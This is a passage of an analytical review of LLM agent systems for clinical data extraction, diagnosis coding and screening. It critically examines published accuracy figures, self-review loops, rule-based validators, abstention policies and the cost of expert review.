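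In the first pass, Llama 3.3 70B answered a separate question about each variable, with relevant sections of reference guidelines in the prompt. Each later round gave the model its earlier values for all the variables together. The model checked them for contradictions with each other, the note or the guidelines, and returned a revised set. A case was finished when two consecutive rounds gave the same values.

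| Stage | Categorical variables, mean F1 | Measurements exactly right | Cases changed in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, no guidelines | 75.8 | 83.1% | – |
| First pass, with guidelines | 82.8 | 80.6% | – |
| Round 1 | 90.3 | 88.7% | 195 |
| Round 2 | 90.9 | 89.5% | 54 |
| Round 10 | 91.1 | 89.5% | 24 |
| Round 11 | 90.6 | 89.5% | 24 |

About 90% of the improvement came in the first round. The guidelines had helped with the categories but made the measurements slightly less accurate, so the loop raised the share of correct measurements by 8.9 points over a single pass with the guidelines but by 6.4 points over one without them.

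Huang, Nezafati and colleagues describe the method as pure self-reflection, but the review had the values of the other variables and a prompt with worked examples of contradictions, neither of which the first pass had. These additions may explain the gain, which looks surprising next to the experiments in which models reviewed their own arithmetic. A single call that asked for all twelve variables together, with the same examples, might have achieved part of the gain, but the paper's comparison does not include one.

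In one case the tumour extended to the distal end of the specimen, the end further along the bowel. The first pass correctly recorded a distance of 0 cm to the distal margin, but it also recorded 0.5 cm to the closest margin and described all margins as free of tumour. The closest margin cannot be further away than the distal one, and the review corrected both mistakes. The review did not correct the tumour site, which was recorded as the caecum, the pouch where the large bowel begins. The tumour was actually in the next section, the ascending colon. To notice that error, the model would have had to work out where in the 17 cm specimen the tumour lay.

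Another case required similar geometry. The specimen was 27 cm of caecum and ascending colon, and the tumour was more than 15 cm from the proximal end. The caecum is at most about 9 cm long, so the tumour had to be in the ascending colon. The model answered "cecum", probably because the note described a perforation there, and it repeated this answer in every review while quoting the distances that contradicted it. A program could do this subtraction and return a specific message if somebody had given it the length of the caecum.

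Comparing an answer with the note can also confirm an error. A third note placed the tumour "within the proximal aspect of the ascending colon", and the model gave the same location. The reference answer was the caecum, because the pathologist's measurements put the tumour almost at the start of the large bowel.

### Values that settle and values that do not

After ten rounds, 24 of the 217 cases were still changing. In each, one or two variables alternated between two permitted values. For one patient, the model alternated between a tumour that had grown into the surrounding fat and one that had invaded a neighbouring structure, quoting the same sentence as evidence for both. With the temperature at zero, further rounds would only repeat the cycle. The published F1 of 91.1 comes from the better of the two alternating states. A deployed system could not have identified which state was better,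 though the other scores only half a point lower.

An agent could hand such unsettled cases to a person, but here that would have caught at most about a third of the errors. The published accuracies imply about 141 wrong values among the roughly 1,690 that the researchers scored. The 24 unsettled cases had at most two alternating variables each, or 48 values in total, so the loop had settled on at least 93 of the wrong values.

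The scored values also exclude the hardest kind of case for a retry loop, where the note does not give the answer. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues removed about 35 per cent of the 2,604 values because the reference answer conflicted with the note or was imprecise, such as "cannot be determined". For the distance to the distal margin, only 82 of 217 cases remained, largely because many notes give no figure. The accuracy scores therefore do not show whether the agent left a missing distance blank or invented one.

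The researchers tested the same method on two other cancers. In 200 reports of Ewing sarcoma, a rare bone cancer, it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on the staining pattern of the protein CD99 from 87.0 to 92.7 per cent. These percentages fit 192 scored reports, with 167 right before and 178 after, a net gain of 11.

Llama 3.3 had to determine the tumour stage from 100 lung cancer reports. The stage depends on the extent of the primary tumour (pT), the lymph nodes (pN) and distant spread. With the loop, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 88.4 per cent for pT, from 88.5 to 94.8 for pN, and from 68.0 to 83.3 for the stage. If errors in pT and pN were independent and distant spread caused no errors, combining the parts correctly would have given the right stage in about 75 per cent of cases at first and 84 per cent afterwards. Actual stage accuracy was below this estimate at first but close to it afterwards,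 so the loop may have repaired many cases where the model had combined correct parts into the wrong stage. A program with the staging table could do that step without a language model.

The size of this last gain is uncertain. The paper gives the initial stage accuracy as 0.6796, and no number of correct answers out of 100 or fewer produces that proportion. The before and after figures may cover different sets of cases.

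### Written rules, a second model and the option of no answer

In all three tests, a language model decided whether the values agreed. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) describes CLEAR-Med, a system that uses ordinary code for part of that check. It answers questions about a table with about 1,300 variables for each of 532 newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen. A version of ChatGPT writes a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. A program then checks the draft, the query and the result against fixed rules on the choice of patients and columns, missing data in denominators, arithmetic, units and permitted ranges.

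If the draft passes, Claude, a model from another provider, reviews it alongside the question and a "constraint card", a set of clinical conditions that people wrote beforehand. Claude can accept the answer, ask for a repair or abstain (give no answer), but it cannot supply its own number. To ask for a repair, Claude sends an instruction to the first agent, which must write and run a new query. If the second attempt also fails, or if Claude's reply is missing or malformed, the system abstains.

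In an invented example, 480 of the 532 children have a recorded outcome, and 120 of those 480 are disabled. An agent that divides 120 by 532 reports 22.6 per cent instead of 25. Both figures are plausible, but a rule that excludes children with missing outcomes from the denominator catches the error. If the question were about moderate or severe disability and the agent counted only severe cases, that rule would miss the error, and only a condition on how disability is defined could catch it.

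Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every answer the system releases satisfies every rule, provided that the checks are correct and the database runs the query faithfully. This follows almost directly from the design, because the system withholds any answer that fails a rule. It guarantees nothing about clinical judgements that nobody turned into rules. For those, they split the chance of releasing a wrong answer on the first attempt into three factors:

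P(wrong and released) = P(wrong) × P(passes the rules, if wrong) × P(model accepts, if wrong and past the rules)

The last factor applies only to errors that the rules missed, which may be harder to recognise than the average error. Using a model from a different provider helps less than expected, because strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

The published experiments tested only the first agent, so they do not show how often the system abstains or how it performs with any of the checks removed. The first agent answered 25 questions five times each and was right in 83 of 125 responses (66.4 per cent, interval 48.0 to 83.2). ChatGPT, given the table in its prompt but no database tools, was right in 15. The agent got every count and odds ratio right, but it was right in only half of its responses to questions with several conditions and 30 per cent of its responses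 to questions that compared groups. The researchers used errors on these questions to correct the prompts and the reference answers, so accuracy on new questions could be lower.

A third of the responses were therefore wrong before any validation. The table shows how different policies would handle 100 questions, assuming that the agent is right 66.4 per cent of the time, the rules miss half of the wrong answers, and the second model misses half of the wrong answers that the rules miss. It also assumes that the two checks together flag 10 per cent of correct answers and that each new attempt is right half the time.

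| Policy | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 66.4 | 33.6 | 0 |
| Abstain at the first failure | 59.8 | 8.4 | 31.8 |
| One repair, then abstain | 74.1 | 12.4 | 13.5 |
| Retry until an answer passes | 84.7 | 15.3 | 0 |

In this example, allowing one repair instead of abstaining at once turns some abstentions into answers, 14.3 of them correct and 4.0 wrong. If an abstention counts as zero, the repair is worthwhile as long as a wrong answer does less than about 3.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. Further retries add correct and wrong answers in the same ratio here. When the agent repeats its mistakes, the ratio is worse, so abstaining becomes the better choice even when wrong answers are less harmful.

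Dehkalani and colleagues have specified suitable measures for a full test: the share of questions the system answers, the accuracy of those answers, and the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer. In the example with one repair, these would be 86.5, 85.7 and 12.4 per cent. If a test reported only accuracy, a system that seldom answered could look good.

### Does the note support the code?

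Agents that assign diagnosis codes face the opposite difficulty from CLEAR-Med, because few fixed rules determine which diagnoses a note supports. *LearnActCoder* (Ghaffari, Sen and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates that judgement from checking whether a code exists. A GPT-5 agent called the Coder proposes diagnosis codes from a discharge note. A program looks up each code in a table of about 192,000 ICD-10 codes and retrieves its official description. Another GPT-5 agent, the Judge, reads the note, the codes and the descriptions, and either accepts the list or asks the Coder to revise it, for at most three rounds.

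The official description is new information, and it could expose a code that doesn't mean what the Coder intended, like the misdescribed codes in the MIMIC-IV predictions. Almost all the wrong codes were real ones. Of the ICD-10 codes predicted from MIMIC-IV notes, 99.86 per cent were in the table, but only 36 to 45 per cent, depending on the setup, matched the codes the hospital had recorded.

| Setup, on the same 250 MIMIC-IV notes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
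|---|---|---|---|
| Coder alone, one call | 44.8% | 41.3% | 41.1 |
| Coder and Judge | 36.1% | 48.0% | 39.8 |
| Coder and Judge with lessons from past errors | 40.3% | 44.8% | 40.8 |

None of the differences in F1 is statistically significant. The Judge is meant to remove weakly supported codes, but with it the system found more of the hospital's codes and also added more wrong ones. The experiment does not show why. The Coder's instructions favour finding as many codes as possible, and the Judge's requests may have given it more chances to add codes.

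The lessons in the last row come from 25 other notes. After the Coder and the Judge had coded these notes, a separate model compared the results with the hospital's codes, explained the mismatches and turned them into general advice. The Coder received the advice about missed codes, and the Judge received the advice about wrong ones. The lessons showed the agents how the hospital's coding differed from their own, which neither could learn from the note. On MIMIC-IV diagnoses, precision was 4.2 points higher and recall 3.1 points lower with the lessons than in the loop without them.

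The lessons helped more with procedure codes, which depend heavily on billing conventions. On 150 notes from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same source, the lessons raised F1 from 11.5 to 17.4, a gain of 5.9 points (interval 3.3 to 8.6). Raw examples of the same errors raised F1 only to 12.1, and a general written reflection on them raised it to 11.7. Ghaffari and colleagues did not test whether the structured lessons were significantly better than either alternative. Even the best result leaves most procedure codes wrong or missing. Diagnosis codes on the same notes improved by 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

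Scoring against hospital codes complicates all of these results, because coders can use parts of the record that the agent never saw. In the MIMIC-III notes used to build the lessons, the model that explained the errors attributed 243 of 551 missed codes to information absent from the note, but only 13 of 477 wrongly added ones. No professional coder checked this classification, but if it is right, missing documents explain much of the low recall and little of the low precision. To test the Judge directly, researchers could have coders decide whether the note supports each code, then count the unsupported codes the Judge accepted and the supported ones it rejected.

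### Validators that read the same note

SNOW, the Stanford system for prostate biopsies, also has an agent that validates extracted features. This agent can accept a feature, send it back for another extraction or drop it. The validator works from the same notes as the agent that extracted the feature and has no answer key or independent measurement to compare with. If both agents misread how a report gives the length of a cancer, the loop will accept the result.

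The developers tested whether SNOW's features helped predict the return of the cancer within five years. They measured this by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a prediction model ranks a patient whose cancer returned above one whose cancer did not. As with concordance, 0.5 is no better than chance. In the first version of the study, the AUC was 0.691 with ordinary structured data alone. It rose to 0.732 with the addition of features that a language model extracted using clinicians' instructions, to 0.761 with SNOW's features instead, and to 0.771 with features that clinicians extracted by hand. In the revised version, *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), SNOW's features scored higher than the clinicians', at 0.767 against 0.762.

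Neither difference means much, because the study had only 147 patients and the cancer returned in 11 of them. The AUC is calculated from 11 × 136 = 1,496 pairs of patients, each pairing one who had a recurrence with one who did not, so each patient with a recurrence appears in 136 pairs. Moving one such patient from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the AUC by 0.09, several times the gap between SNOW and the clinicians. The developers repeated the analysis with 50 random divisions of the data, which shows how much the result depends on the division but does not increase the number of patients.

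A model can also predict well from incorrectly extracted values. Suppose every biopsy core were 12 mm long and the agent always recorded the length of the cancer in millimetres instead of the percentage of the core it occupied. Every value above zero would be wrong, with 6 in place of 50 and 3 in place of 25, but the patients would stay in the same order. A model that used only this feature could predict recurrence as well as it would with the correct percentages. The error would matter if a doctor read the value or compared it with a treatment threshold.

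The revised study adds 2,084 patients with heart failure from MIMIC-IV. For these patients, SNOW's features gave an AUC of 0.851 for death within 30 days and 0.763 within a year, better than the alternatives tested. This is much stronger evidence that the features are useful for prediction, but the abstract does not report how accurate the extracted values were in either patient group. The heart-failure group had no clinician-made features to compare with, because the developers considered manual extraction infeasible. For the 147 prostate patients, SNOW's values could be compared with the clinicians' values wherever both defined the same feature.

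A system at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, uses a debate among five agents instead of a single validator. The agents, built on the language models Llama and Med42, discuss whether a patient's notes contain signs of cognitive decline, Fierce Healthcare reports in *Study: AI can flag cognitive decline in clinical notes*. The researchers used more than 3,300 notes from 200 patients. Without human guidance, the system reached over 90 per cent of expert-level accuracy. That figure is a ratio to the human-guided result, so it does not measure how many affected patients the agents missed or how many healthy ones they flagged.

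For a screening system, the share of affected patients it finds and the share of other patients it wrongly flags matter more than overall accuracy. How many of its flags are right also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose a system finds 90 per cent of affected patients and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. In a test set where half the patients are affected, 90 per cent of its flags are right. In a clinic where 5 per cent are affected, it flags 4.5 true cases and 9.5 false ones per 100 patients, so only 32 per cent are right. Debate among agents can improve such a system only if it removes false alarms without removing true cases, and measuring that requires comparing results from before and after the debate.

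### Machine time and expert time

The published costs are not directly comparable, because the tasks and hardware differ, but they show where each design spends its effort.

| System | Machine time | Expert contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reflective reasoning | about 2 minutes per case for the first pass, 5 for sixteen rounds of review | guidelines and examples of contradictions |
| CLEAR-Med | about 3 minutes for one test question, before validation | rules and constraint cards |
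| LearnActCoder | under 2 minutes for the first call, about 5 for the whole loop without lessons | 25 notes with recorded codes |
| SNOW | 12 hours for 147 patients | 5 hours of oversight |

For deep reflective reasoning, one or two rounds would have given nearly all of the benefit. LearnActCoder's loop without lessons took about 298 seconds per note on MIMIC-III, roughly three times as long as the first call. With the structured lessons, the time fell to 240 seconds, partly because the agents needed fewer rounds, but the service was also faster during those runs. On MIMIC-IV, the corresponding setup without lessons gave no better F1 than a single call.

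False alarms are also a problem, but the main results for these four systems do not include a false-alarm rate. Huang, Nezafati and colleagues report that the first review changed at least one value in 195 of 217 cases, but they give only the net effect on accuracy. Some of the changes may have made correct answers wrong, as happened with the LLM judge in the database study.

Rules and examples from experts can be reused across many records, whereas reviewing outputs takes expert time for every new record. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* reports a roughly 48-fold reduction in expert effort. SNOW required five hours of oversight, about two minutes per patient, which implies that the manual work took some 240 hours, or more than an hour and a half per patient. In two minutes, a clinician could inspect the feature definitions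 and a few surprising values, but could not reread the notes.

A quick review is also better at removing wrong items than at finding missing ones. To match the hospital's list on MIMIC-IV, a reviewer of the output from LearnActCoder's full system would have to delete about six in ten of the proposed codes and add more than half of the codes the hospital recorded. The reviewer can decide whether to delete a code by checking one claim against the note, but finding the missing codes requires reading the whole note, and sometimes other documents, which is most of the work of coding it from scratch.

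None of these four studies measured how many wrong values a human reviewer would catch. The share may not be high, since a clinician in the eye-clinic audit approved summaries of faulty analyses. The clinician was judging the text, and the errors were in the code. Showing a reviewer the extracted value "percent involved: 6" without the note would create a similar problem. If the note's sentence "cancer involves 6 mm of a 12 mm core" appeared beside the value, a reviewer who knows the convention would have a reasonable chance of seeing the mistake in seconds.
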